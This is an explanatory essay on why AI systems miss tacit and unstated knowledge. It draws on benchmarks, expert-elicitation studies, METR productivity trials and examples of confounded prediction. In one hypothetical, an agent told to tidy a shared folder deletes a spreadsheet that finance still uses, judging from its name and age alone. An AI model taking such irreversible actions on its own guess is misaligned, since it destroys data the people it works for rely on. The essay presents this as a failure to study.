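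Models clearly did worse than people on this test, but it is less clear that they lack taste. With only 92 pairs, each model's score could be off by about 10 percentage points either way. Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs where the proposals answered different research questions. On the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question, models tended to judge how well each proposal answered it, although the instructions warned against this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' scores on those pairs rose by 17 points. In a discussion of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that people had only about ten minutes per proposal and that Fable 5 did little reasoning and could not search the web.

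Baig and colleagues also showed the models examples of researchers' preferences, which improved some models but not others. The models' explanations suggest that they often looked for techniques a particular researcher liked, which is a poor guide to judging the next proposal. A human apprentice might not have done much better with the same examples, because if researchers hardly agree before they talk to each other, most of their first reactions contain little shared knowledge to learn.

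Other tests of research taste have had mixed results. On *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well models design experiments, the best model beat human experts. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed studies better than published work by a leading political scientist, but mostly failed to choose better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) found almost the opposite. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals based on research published up to 2025, and the researchers compared these with what people in the same fields published in 2026. The models chose much the same tasks and methods as people, but rarely arrived at the concrete approaches that people pursued.

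Part of the conflict may come from what the tests reward. A model can design a sound study without guessing which study researchers in the field will carry out. A proposal that nobody pursued might still be good, although in the blind expert reviews for *IdeaTaste*, proposals with ideas that no human paper shared did worst.

If models do have trouble choosing what to work on, the published research they learn from may be part of the reason. Papers describe the ideas that researchers pursued but rarely mention the ones they talked about and dropped, or why.

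### Getting knowledge out of experts

Once Monumental's engineers had seen the bricklayers' hand movement, they could describe it in a sentence. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) used a language model as the observer. They took real conversations between math tutors and children in first to fifth grade, each ending with a mistake by the child. Expert teachers had written down how they would reply. Other researchers had earlier interviewed four expert tutors and turned their answers into a three-step guide. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 320 of the conversations with both novices' and experts' replies, and asked it to write out how the experts think.

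The researchers then recruited people who had never tutored math and gave each group a different guide or no guide. The analysis covers 456 people, most of whom replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring.

| Guide that the novices received | How far they scored below the experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 points |
| Three steps from interviews with experts | 0.43 |
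| GPT-4o's guide, written without the conversations | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's guide from the conversations, limited to three steps | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o's guide from the conversations, with no limit | −0.09 (slightly above) |

The unrestricted guide from the conversations scored about half a point higher than the interview guide, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Studying what experts did therefore seems to have worked better than asking them about it.

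However, probably little of this knowledge was tacit. The guide had a clear advantage over the interviews in caring, but not in usefulness. It told novices to start by acknowledging the child's effort, and about 60% of their replies opened with something like "Good try". An expert tutor could easily have put this advice into words. The interview guide did include encouragement, but only as one of ten possible strategies, where a novice could overlook it.

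The scoring is another weak point. When GPT-4o followed the guide it had written from the conversations, its replies scored about 0.7 points higher than the experts' replies. If the aim is to recover what experts know, this suggests that the scores partly measure something else. Eight experienced tutors broadly agreed with GPT-4o's ratings, but the correlation was 0.71 overall and only 0.54 for usefulness. Nobody measured whether the children learned more. But the guide did contain something specific to math. GPT-4o did about as well overall with general tips on correcting students, but its replies were more useful when it followed its own guide.

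An AI system can also interview people to gather knowledge that they could state if asked. Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, built an agent that asks one employee after another what the columns in a company's data table mean. After each answer, it updates its description of the table, looks for gaps and chooses whom to ask next. In 864 simulations of companies with 20 to 200 employees, the agent's final description mentioned every column 94.9% of the time. It often did this without reaching the one employee who knew everything.

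However, the employees were language models, and each had a written description of what it knew. The simulations therefore contained no tacit knowledge in the strict sense. They tested whether an agent can find facts scattered around an organization. That is a real problem, but it is easier when everybody can describe what they know and will answer questions. Mentioning a column is also an easy test to pass, and the column descriptions averaged only 2.65 for coherence on a five-point scale. Zuin and colleagues have started trying the agent with real employees at Kunumi, where they work, and say that early results show better documentation.

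### Why experts may keep quiet

Employees may well object to AI learning from their work. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) reports a survey experiment with full-time workers in the United States. When workers learned that data about how they do their jobs can train AI to replace their expertise, they withheld some of that data because they were worried about their careers. According to La Nación, workers also thought they had a lot of unwritten knowledge about their organizations and could hide much of it from their employers. The researchers also offered to buy participants' survey data, and those who had watched a video about how such data could train AI were less willing to sell. Refusing to sell survey answers is much easier than hiding knowledge from a manager every day, so the experiment does not show how much people would hold back at work.

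An employer can try to capture tacit knowledge by recording what people do, which may not require their cooperation but can make them angry. Employees at Meta objected strongly to a program that recorded their keystrokes and mouse movements to train AI. Recordings also miss much of what matters, such as what a salesperson knows about a customer's preferences or why someone rejected an option.

The workers in the survey wanted to own their data individually. In Cullen and colleagues' economic model, individual ownership stops workers from withholding knowledge but may leave them all worse off. Suppose ten people do similar work and one sells a full record of how she does it. The company can now automate much of what the other nine do, so they have less to bargain with. Each worker therefore has a reason to sell before the others do.

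This may help to explain why Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect senior professionals to turn their experience into data that trains their replacements. The professionals do this because it pays them, a problem the paper calls the "Codifier's Curse". The paper's model also has a "Missing Junior Loop", in which companies automate the routine work through which beginners become experts. Both processes reduce the number of people who can check what machines produce, while the amount to check grows. This is theory, and the survey suggests at least some experts would resist. How much knowledge reaches the machines probably depends a lot on who gets paid for it.

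In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2026) shows that beginners can be worse off even if there are as many entry-level jobs as before. In his model, people live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Novices learn tacit skills by working alongside an expert, and end up as skilled as that expert. The best experts have more applicants than places. Novices can offer only their labor in exchange for a place, because they have no savings and cannot borrow against skills that a lender could never repossess.

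In Ide's model, automation raises output immediately but can slow growth because fewer apprentices learn from the best practitioners, and the long-term loss can outweigh the gain. For example, an excellent baker with six apprentices might buy a machine that does the work of two. Those two find jobs with a mediocre baker who could not get help before, so everyone still has a job and the town has more bread. But the next generation will include four excellent bakers instead of six, so there will be fewer of them to train the generation after that.

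The opposite can happen if machines save the best experts so much time that those experts expand and take on more novices in total. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the pessimistic case better, because junior workers have done relatively badly in the occupations most exposed to AI. But his model assumes that novices learn only from the expert they work for. If guides like the one in the tutoring study teach real skill, a mediocre mentor would matter less. The available data also do not show where the displaced juniors go next, though there are anecdotes about graduates joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them.

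## What goes wrong when an instruction leaves things unsaid?

Most instructions leave out ordinary facts that would be easy to state, and people usually have good reason to omit them. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice argued that people in a conversation assume that the others are cooperating, which includes giving as much information as the listener needs and no more. In his example, a driver says he is out of petrol and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. She does not add that it is open, because the driver can work out that her remark would be pointless if it were shut.

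People can safely leave something unsaid when it is part of what the psychologist Herbert Clark called common ground, meaning what they both know and know that they share. Common ground can come from belonging to the same community, being in the same place, or what they have already said to each other. Two accountants don't need to explain what a ledger is, and two people at a table can say "pass me that". Clark also stressed that listeners keep showing whether they have understood. A puzzled look or a quick "which one?" usually exposes a wrong assumption before it does any harm.

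A language model has much of the community knowledge because it appears in the training text. But the model was not present when people discussed the task, and it has earlier conversations only if someone has put them in its context. Because its replies are fluent, people can easily forget this and write to it as they would to a colleague.

### Tidying a shared folder

Suppose Priya runs a project with a shared folder of 400 files, and she writes, "Please tidy up the project folder by Thursday." If she sends this to Tom, who has been on the team for a year, he already knows what she left out. The client gets access to the folder on Thursday, so it has to look presentable. The finance department's quarterly report takes its figures from a spreadsheet called "budget_old". The client approved the third draft of the contract over the phone, although a different draft has "final" in its name.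 Tom therefore moves the duplicates into an archive, leaves the spreadsheet alone and puts the third draft at the top.

Now suppose Priya sends the same message to an agent, an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human input. The agent can see the files' names, sizes, dates and contents. "budget_old" looks outdated from its name and nobody has edited it for 14 months, so the agent deletes it, and finance doesn't find out until the end of the quarter.

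The agent could have discovered some of what Tom knows. With permission to open Priya's calendar and the finance report, it could have found Thursday's meeting and the link to the spreadsheet. The phone call left no record, so the agent could have learned about it only by asking. Tom might struggle to explain how he can tell what this client considers tidy. The agent's training text surely included warnings about deleting old files that something else still uses, but the agent did not apply them here.

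Colleagues can also miss what goes unsaid. Mary Shaw, a software engineering researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a real case in *Correctness, confidence, and context*. An engineer named Binns worked on software that measures wafers in a semiconductor factory. His component collected some data only for its own use. When he changed what it collected, people elsewhere complained because they had come to rely on that data. He had never published it, nobody had told him that others used it, and he had no reason to ask.

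### How a specification drifts from the need

Shaw sets out the stages between what people need and what a computer does. Someone with a need describes it in a requirement, written in the language of the world. A developer turns the requirement into a specification, written in the language of the machine, and writes code to meet that specification. Each step relies on knowledge that the written version leaves out. The requirement won't match the need if the client doesn't mention an expectation, and the specification won't match the requirement if the developer doesn't understand the client's trade.

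She illustrates the second kind of error with a chemical reactor, a case that the safety researcher Nancy Leveson described forty years ago. A computer controlled the intensity of the reaction by adding small amounts of a catalyst. If a fault occurred, the program was required to leave all controlled variables as they were. The system engineers meant things like temperature and pressure, but the programmers took the phrase to mean values in the software, such as the setting of the catalyst valve. When a fault occurred just after the computer had opened the valve, the program left it open, as its specification required, and the reactor overheated.

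Testing the program against its specification would not have caught this, because the program met its specification. The same thing can happen when an AI system writes software from a request in plain English. Shaw worries that going straight from the request to running code skips checking whether the specification is faithful to the requirement. If the system also writes the tests, it may build the same misreading into both the code and the tests. An agent that took "tidy up" to mean "delete whatever nobody has edited for a year" could check its work on Priya's folder and find no mistakes.

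Shaw divides missing context into implicit context, which one could in principle infer from other information, and tacit context, which nobody has documented and people often cannot put into words. Her "tacit" is broader than Polanyi's, since it would include the phone call about the contract, which anyone on the line could repeat. Her division is still useful for asking, about any failure, whether the machine could have found the missing fact.

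### Missing facts and overlooked facts

Researchers have built tests for both situations. In *Ambig-SWE* (2025), the model can get the missing fact only by asking. The test adapts SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software projects in which automatic tests check whether a model's fix works. The researchers made the problem descriptions incomplete, then compared models that had to proceed without asking with models that could ask a user questions. Interaction improved results by up to 74% in relative terms; a gain of that size would take a model from solving 20 problems out of 100 to solving about 35. Where interaction helped, the model was already able to write the fix and lacked only the information. However, the models often failed to distinguish complete descriptions from incomplete ones.

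Some missing facts matter much more than others. *Asking What Matters* (2026) examined 700 incomplete programming tasks to find out which kinds of information affect success and which questions users can answer. It uses Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing credit among things that work together. In an invented example, an agent solves 20% of tasks with a bare description, 30% if the error message is added, 40% if a description of the correct behavior is added instead, and 60% with both. The description of the correct behavior adds 20 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes after the error message, so its Shapley value is the average, 25 points. The error message adds 10 or 20, so its value is 15. An agent that can ask only one question should therefore ask what the program is supposed to do, provided the user knows.

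In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested the opposite situation, where the agent cannot ask anyone but can find what it needs by looking. They wrote 205 scenarios set on a simulated iPhone. In one, the user wants to connect a colleague's wireless earphones so that they can each wear one and listen to a podcast. Stereo sends different sound to each ear, and this phone's balance setting favors the right side, so after connecting the earphones, the agent has to look at the audio settings, switch to mono and center the balance. Switching to mono pauses the podcast, so the agent then has to press play.

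The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 39.5% and Gemini 3 Pro in 38.5%. GPT-5.2-pro met about 73% of the individual requirements in an average scenario. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter reviewed 156 partly successful attempts, concentrating on cases where the agent could have discovered what it needed. Agents often acted on what they saw at the start without looking further, switched on a main feature but missed a setting it depended on, or changed something without checking whether the change should be temporary. Giving models more time to reason raised the scores of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 by only about 1.5 percentage points, and left the other models' scores unchanged or slightly lower.

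These scores make models look worse than they are in everyday use. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed, which excluded everything that all the models could do. The failures still show a problem that better access would not fix, because the agents already had access and did not look.

*HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi et al., 2026) puts the clues in the user's own message. Its 400 messages come from fictional people who have far fewer options than a reader might assume, such as refugees without papers or workers who cannot legally leave their employer. These people don't explain their limits because, as Grice noted, people rarely state what is normal in their lives. In one scenario, a doctoral student in the United States cannot attend her father's burial because of a travel ban. A model that misses this may suggest applying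 for an emergency visa.

When Iranmanesh and colleagues showed 200 of the messages to people from the countries concerned, those people recognized the writer's situation in 94.5% of cases. Models often recognized it too, but their advice was weaker. A model acting as judge scored the answers from 1 to 5, and all 15 models scored lower for giving advice that the person could follow than for understanding the situation, by an average of 24%. The two scores are on separate scales, and a 4 may be easier to earn for understanding than for advice, so the direction of the gap is more informative than its size. The gap resembles the car wash results, in which models could supply a fact when asked directly but still ignored it in their answer.

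A poor score on an unstated requirement can also be the test designer's fault. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) reviewed 80 tests of whether agents behave safely and found that 61% never tell the agent to do so. One expects agents to refuse to forge a passport, though its instructions never put safety above obedience. Few people would object to that expectation, but the tests differ, and sometimes conflict, over what common sense requires, so an agent can fail one test by doing what another requires. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter tried to avoid this by keeping a scenario only if its author and two independent experts all considered it fair.

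### Experienced programmers in their own code

These tests use invented users or doctored descriptions, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomized trial on real work. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had contributed to their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged over 1.1 million lines of code and had strict quality standards. The programmers listed 246 tasks they already wanted to do, each taking about two hours, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided, for each task, whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models at the time.

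The trial measured the proportional change in the time a task took:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The programmers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Experts in economics forecast a 39% cut, and experts in machine learning forecast 38%. After adjusting for how hard each task was, the trial found that AI increased the time by 19%, so a task that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it. Even after the trial, the programmers estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%.

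Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, including the AI's lack of unwritten knowledge about the code. One programmer compared the AI to a new contributor who edits the wrong place. Another said his team knew what data the program would have to handle, so they knew one odd line had to stay for the sake of older versions. The model did not have this information, and he found it very hard to supply.

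Such remarks show that the problem occurred, but not how much time the programmers lost to it. The programmers were also wrong about whether AI was helping them overall, though it is easier to notice a bad edit than to estimate an average over months. AI also slowed them down more on kinds of task they knew well, which fits the idea that they had knowledge the AI lacked. But there is a simpler explanation. An expert who can do something quickly has little time to save and still has to read what the AI produces. Other likely causes of the slowdown include the size of the projects and the AI's unreliable output, of which the programmers accepted fewer than 44% of suggestions. To isolate the effect of unwritten knowledge, someone would have to write it down for half of the tasks and see whether the AI was more useful on those.

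METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original programmers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI now appeared to cut the original group's task time by 18%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. The estimate for the new recruits was a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase, so both intervals include no effect.

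METR itself considers these numbers unreliable, mainly because programmers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to join a study that would make them do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks that they did not want to do unaided. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks, and AI would halve the time for three of them and make no difference to the rest. If she keeps those three out of the study, her results will show no benefit from AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged people further. Participants who ran several agents at once could not say how long each task had taken.

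METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than it measured, and larger than in early 2025. That is plausible, but a larger speedup doesn't show that the tools had acquired the missing knowledge, because some participants said they now chose different types of task, which suited the AI's strengths. A programmer who gives an agent work that needs little background can save a lot of time even if the agent knows no more about her project than before.

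### Is the gap closing?

Newer models seem better at acting on what a user leaves unsaid. *HearsayBench* has the most recent results. The scores below run from 1 to 5, and a higher harm score means safer advice.

| Model | Understood the situation | Advice the person could follow | Physical harm | Social harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.72 | 2.75 | 2.73 | 2.45 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 4.41 | 4.17 | 3.48 | 2.68 |
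| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.87 | 2.92 | 3.12 | 2.78 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.15 | 3.63 | 2.99 | 2.73 |

GPT-6.1-Sol lost only about 5% between understanding and advice, compared with 26% for GPT-5.5. Scores for social harm, which covers advice that could lead an employer, family or community to punish the person who follows it, improved much less. For this measure, the judge scored answers against the full hidden situation, not only the clues in the message. To do well, a model would need to know how a particular employer or family is likely to react, which people learn by living in those situations and seldom write about. Claude Opus 4.8 gave more practical advice than the smaller Sonnet 4.6, but its advice was no safer.

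*Implicit Intelligence* reports less orderly results, though for older models. GPT-5 met all the requirements in 44.9% of scenarios, GPT-5.1 in 20.5% and GPT-5.2 in 33.7%. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter suggest that this ability depends more on what developers emphasize in training than on general capability. They also used several of the tested models to select the scenarios, which makes small differences between models hard to interpret.

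Much of the evidence for rapid AI progress comes from tasks that are clearly specified. In November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on about 11 weeks of access to the company's internal data. Its main conclusion, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that Anthropic is probably improving its models on "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, although METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

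A well-specified task already includes the facts that Priya left out of her message, so a model can get much better at such tasks without getting better at noticing when a fact is missing. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate the real improvement. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence, which seems wise because programmers in an earlier trial thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

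Two weeks later, METR published results on more open-ended work in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models may have lacked the skill. But METR's staff know which tests they have already tried, which they have the resources to run and which questions they are stuck on, and a new employee without that background might have done badly too.

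The gap is probably narrowing for facts that a model can infer or look up, because better models search more thoroughly and draw better inferences. But in the case of the phone call about the contract, even an agent that is very good at finding files can't find out which draft the client approved unless it asks.

### Files, memory, records and questions

One remedy is to write the missing facts down in advance. Many programmers now keep a context file in their project, a text file of background and instructions that an agent reads before it starts work. A line saying that finance uses "budget_old" would have saved the spreadsheet. But whoever writes the file has to think of that line, and people leave things out of files for the same reasons they leave them out of instructions.

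People can leave out something important even when they mean to be helpful. Shaw recounts a project from the 1990s in which David Garlan and colleagues tried to build a system from ready-made parts, which the developers had documented in good faith. Several of the parts were each built to run the main event loop, the central cycle in which a program waits for something to happen and responds to it. Each developer had assumed that their own part would be in charge, and Garlan's team discovered the conflict only when they put the parts together.

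Adding everything that might matter doesn't solve the problem either. Files go out of date, and a long file can make the most important line easy to miss, as longer instructions did in the car wash tests.

John Cutler, who blogs about product development as cutlefish, adds that people who ask an expert for context often cannot say what they need. He suspects that designing AI to pick up context by working alongside people would be better than continuing to ask people to write more down. While his own team was devising elaborate ways to give an AI the right context, they realized they had not agreed on what that context was, and held a meeting. A reader commented on his post that whoever explains things well will tend to write the context file, and that nobody may check it against the judgment of a quieter colleague who knows more.

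Memory needs less effort from the user. When finance complains about the missing spreadsheet, the agent can save a note and read it before the next job. The note can only prevent a repeat of the mistake, and only if the agent draws the right lesson. A note such as "never delete spreadsheets" would leave the folder full of junk, and "keep budget_old" will become wrong when finance changes its report. Users should be able to read and correct these notes, since an outdated one can mislead the agent long after everyone has forgotten it.

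A company can also give the agent access to its records. Shaw mentions Unblocked, a tool that tries to reconstruct the background to a software project from notes and conversations, and needs access to all internal discussions to do so. Several papers at a 2026 conference on software architecture reported using AI to work out a system's design from its code. The AI largely succeeded in identifying the parts and how they depend on each other, but largely failed to recover the ideas behind the structure. Those ideas had often existed only in people's heads or in conversation.

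Even thorough records can omit the cues people rely on. Shaw visited a chemical plant that had just built a central control room, where staff could monitor data from the whole site. The room gave them less control than they had expected. Experienced operators had been using a new smell, a change in a sound or a whiff of oil to anticipate trouble as they walked around the plant, and they could not notice any of these from the control room. The company was looking for a way to have both the central data and the cues operators picked up on foot.

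The more records an agent can open, the more information it may have to withhold without being told to. One of Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's examples is a request to forward a project's email thread to a new vendor. An agent that can read the thread can also read the team's internal comments about pricing, and the user assumes that the vendor will not see them.

Asking is the only one of these remedies that can reach a fact nobody has recorded. Whether it is worthwhile depends on three quantities. Let p be the probability that the answer would change what the agent does, L the loss that this change would prevent, and c the cost of interrupting someone. A question is worth asking if

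p × L > c

Suppose there is a 2% chance that someone still needs "budget_old", and finance would lose five hours without it. The expected loss is six minutes, so the agent should ask Priya if answering takes her one minute. But if it asks a one-minute question about each of the 400 files, she will spend more than six and a half hours answering, and it would have been better for her to tidy the folder herself. She would probably start clicking "yes" without reading long before the end. A better question is whether any other team uses files in the folder, because the answer covers most of the risk.

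The rule is hard to apply because the agent has to estimate p. If it doesn't suspect that another department might use the spreadsheet, it will set p near zero and not ask. This is why the difficulty models had recognizing incomplete descriptions in *Ambig-SWE* matters so much. Even if the agent asks, the user may not know the answer. Priya, for example, may never have heard of finance's report. People also often don't want a background agent to interrupt them, which is why Sirdeshmukh and Wetter ruled out questions in their test.

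The agent can also reduce L without knowing anything about the finance department. If it archives old files instead of deleting them, and leaves Priya a list of what it moved, finance can fix a wrong guess about "budget_old" in a few minutes.

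## How can a machine be confidently wrong about something people understand?

The agent that deleted "budget_old" had decent evidence that the file was junk, since most spreadsheets that look outdated and that nobody has edited for 14 months are. But it lacked the information that finance still used this one. In *Prediction Machines*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb argue that machines make their most dangerous mistakes in cases like this, where the data show a clear pattern but only people know what produced it.

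The three economists treat AI as a technology for prediction, which they define as using available information to fill in missing information. The missing information can be about the future, but it can also be about the past or present, such as whether a payment was made with a stolen card. On this view, when someone asks Amazon's assistant Alexa for the capital of Delaware, Alexa predicts that the person is looking for the word "Dover". They expect people to use prediction in many new places as it gets cheaper, just as cheap arithmetic eventually turned photography from a chemical process into a digital one.

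### Who predicts better?

The book takes Rumsfeld's three categories, adds unknown knowns, and asks of each whether a machine or a person is likely to predict better. Bylin (2022), in *Book: Prediction Machines*, summarizes the answers, which come to roughly this:

| Category | What the machine has | Who predicts better |
|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Plenty of relevant data | The machine |
| Known unknowns | Too little data, and people know it is too little | Sometimes people |
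| Unknown unknowns | No data, because nothing like it has happened | Neither |
| Unknown knowns | Plenty of data, but not the reason behind the pattern | People who know the reason |

People and machines can also correct each other's mistakes. In a 2016 contest to detect breast cancer, an algorithm was right 92.5% of the time and pathologists 96.6%, but combining their predictions raised accuracy to 99.5%. The improvement implies that they tended to make mistakes on different cases.

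For rare events, the book suggests having the machine handle common cases and refer cases to a person when its confidence is low. This is a sensible protection against known unknowns, but it doesn't help with unknown knowns, because the machine's confidence is high in those cases and it never refers them to a person.

A machine's confidence normally reflects how well a pattern fits the data. It reveals little about the data-generating process, the real causes behind the data. A pattern that fits the data usually matches those causes closely enough that nobody notices the difference until somebody acts on the prediction.

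### A hotel that raises its prices

The book's main example is a hotel. Suppose it has 100 rooms. On a low-season night it charges 100 and sells 50 of them, which brings in 5,000. On a high-season night it charges 200 and sells 90, which brings in 18,000. A machine that has only the prices and the sales can fit them perfectly with

rooms sold = 10 + 0.4 × price

According to this formula, the hotel sells another 0.4 rooms for every 1 it adds to the price. The formula predicts that charging 200 in low season too would fill 90 rooms and bring in revenue of 18,000 a night.

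Anyone who has booked a holiday can see the mistake. More people want to travel in high season, and the hotel charges more because it knows they are coming. The season is a confounder, a cause of two things at once that makes one look like the cause of the other. Suppose that within either season, each extra 1 on the price actually loses 0.4 rooms. Then

low season: rooms sold = 90 − 0.4 × price

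high season: rooms sold = 170 − 0.4 × price

At 200 in low season, the hotel sells 10 rooms and earns 2,000. It would have earned 5,000 by leaving the price alone.

The two formulas also show where the misleading pattern comes from. At any price, the hotel sells 80 more rooms in high season than in low season. Charging 100 more drives away 40 of those bookings. The records contain only the net result, 40 more rooms sold at the higher price.

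Developers usually test a model by holding back some of the data and checking whether the model predicts it well. That test would not reveal the problem here. The nights that the hotel holds back also have 50 rooms sold at 100 and 90 sold at 200, so the wrong formula gets every one of them right. A formula with the true effect of price but no information about the season would do much worse. The best such formula, 130 − 0.4 × price, is off by 40 rooms every night.

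Athey (2019), in *The Impact of Machine Learning on Economics*, explains that if high prices and high sales go together in the data, a model that captures the true effect of price will fit a test sample from the same data less well than a model that captures only the pattern. It does better only when somebody changes the prices. The pattern is enough for some questions, such as when a hotel chain wants to estimate how full its competitors are and can see their prices but not their bookings. High prices are a good sign of a full hotel, partly because hotels use software that raises the price as rooms sell. But a chain that used the same model to set its own prices could do itself serious harm, because the model would predict that raising prices fills rooms.

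The hotel could settle the matter cheaply by charging 110 instead of 100 on randomly chosen low-season nights. The machine's formula predicts 54 rooms sold at that price, but the hotel would sell about 46. After enough of these nights to rule out luck, the hotel would know that a higher price reduces bookings. It would also find that its best low-season price is about 112, which earns only about 60 more a night than 100.

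So the manager had been charging nearly the right price. Her knowledge of the seasons had shaped every price in the records, but the records did not include her reasons. Adding a column for the season would not be enough to fix this, because in this example every low-season night has one price and every high-season night has another. The machine still couldn't determine how much of the difference in sales came from the price.

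When an experiment is impractical, economists look for a price change unrelated to demand. If the hotel's laundry costs go up and it passes the increase on to guests, the price rises without any change in how many people want to visit. Athey notes that a model using only this kind of variation often predicts sales much less accurately, which economists accept in order to learn how price affects sales. *Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations* applied a related approach to real hotels. It compared actual prices with those recommended by software, controlling for many other factors, and obtained accurate estimates even for one type of room in one season. This is encouraging, but the work required specialists who already knew that the raw pattern would mislead them.

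### Chess and advertising

The book's chess example has the same structure. In recorded games, players who give up their queen often go on to win. A machine that learned only this might give up its queen as soon as it could. Strong players make the sacrifice when they have seen a winning continuation, so the continuation explains both the sacrifice and the win.

A different gap appears when a company has advertised heavily in every month on record. A machine can predict next month's sales well as long as the advertising continues, but it cannot work out from those records what would happen if the advertising stopped, because they include no month without it. This problem can arise even without a confounder.

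The problem also arises in choosing who sees an advertisement. Athey reports that, as of 2017, Facebook's tool for advertisers optimized for clicks rather than the advertisement's effect. Suppose a hotel can show its advertisement to 100 people who have already searched for it by name or to 100 who have never heard of it. In the first group, 30 people click and book, but 28 of them would have booked anyway. In the second group, only five click and book, but none would have booked otherwise. A tool that optimizes for clicks will choose the first group, which brings the hotel two extra bookings instead of five.

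### The asthma patients

The cases so far would cost a company money, but a project in the mid-1990s came closer to doing serious harm. Researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One model learned rules that people could read, and one of those rules was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

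Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain that the pattern was real. Pneumonia patients with asthma usually went straight into intensive care, and the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. But the models were supposed to help decide who needed to go to hospital. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent these patients home without the treatment that had lowered their death rate.

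The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. On one set of patients they scored an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each fact about a patient. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use with patients. It had learned the same false lesson about asthma, but anyone could see the weight it gave asthma and change it.

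The researchers could also have repaired the networks, for instance by retraining them without the asthma patients, but they worried because they could not see what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially intensive treatment, a network might have learned to associate pregnancy with lower risk, and nobody would have known to correct it.

Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a newer kind of model that graphs the effect of each fact about the patient. They used records of 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. The model scored 0.857, slightly above the less readable methods they tested, so on these data making the model readable did not reduce accuracy. It had learned that asthma lowers risk, but the researchers could see this in the asthma graph and delete or redraw it.

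In other graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, received earlier and more aggressive care, but they would have had to investigate before changing anything. Patients also appeared safer if nobody had measured the urea in their blood, probably because doctors tend not to order the test for someone who looks healthy. If so, the model was indirectly using the doctors' own assessment. If a hospital began testing everyone, the model would lose that information and its predictions would get worse.

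A readable model helps people catch errors only if they know enough to be suspicious. Any doctor would question the idea that asthma protects people from pneumonia, but a false pattern that agreed with medical opinion would probably go unnoticed.

### What experiments, practice games and reading can fix

The book came out in 2018, and there are now good replies to its examples. The most general is to run experiments, which a machine can do itself. Athey describes bandit methods, a branch of machine learning in which the system repeatedly chooses between trying something new and doing what has worked best so far. A hotel's pricing software could use them to test small price changes every week, and the results would soon show that guests dislike paying more.

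But some experiments are too dangerous or too slow. Doctors cannot send randomly chosen asthma patients home to see how many die. Caruana and colleagues say that changing or randomizing patients' care to get better data is usually unethical. A company that stops advertising for a month may learn little about what would happen over five years.

Chess programs avoid these problems by practicing. A program that plays against itself can give up its queen in thousands of games, lose most of them, and learn when the sacrifice works. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero became stronger than the best chess programs by starting from the rules and playing only against itself. The book's chess example therefore no longer describes how the best programs learn.

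Practice works so well in chess because the rules determine exactly what each move does to the board, and losing a game does almost no harm. Nobody has equivalent rules for how a hotel's guests behave. The company could build a simulator from its records. But if the simulator used the formula above, simulated tourists would book more rooms whenever the price went up in February, and practicing with them would make the machine more confident in its mistake.

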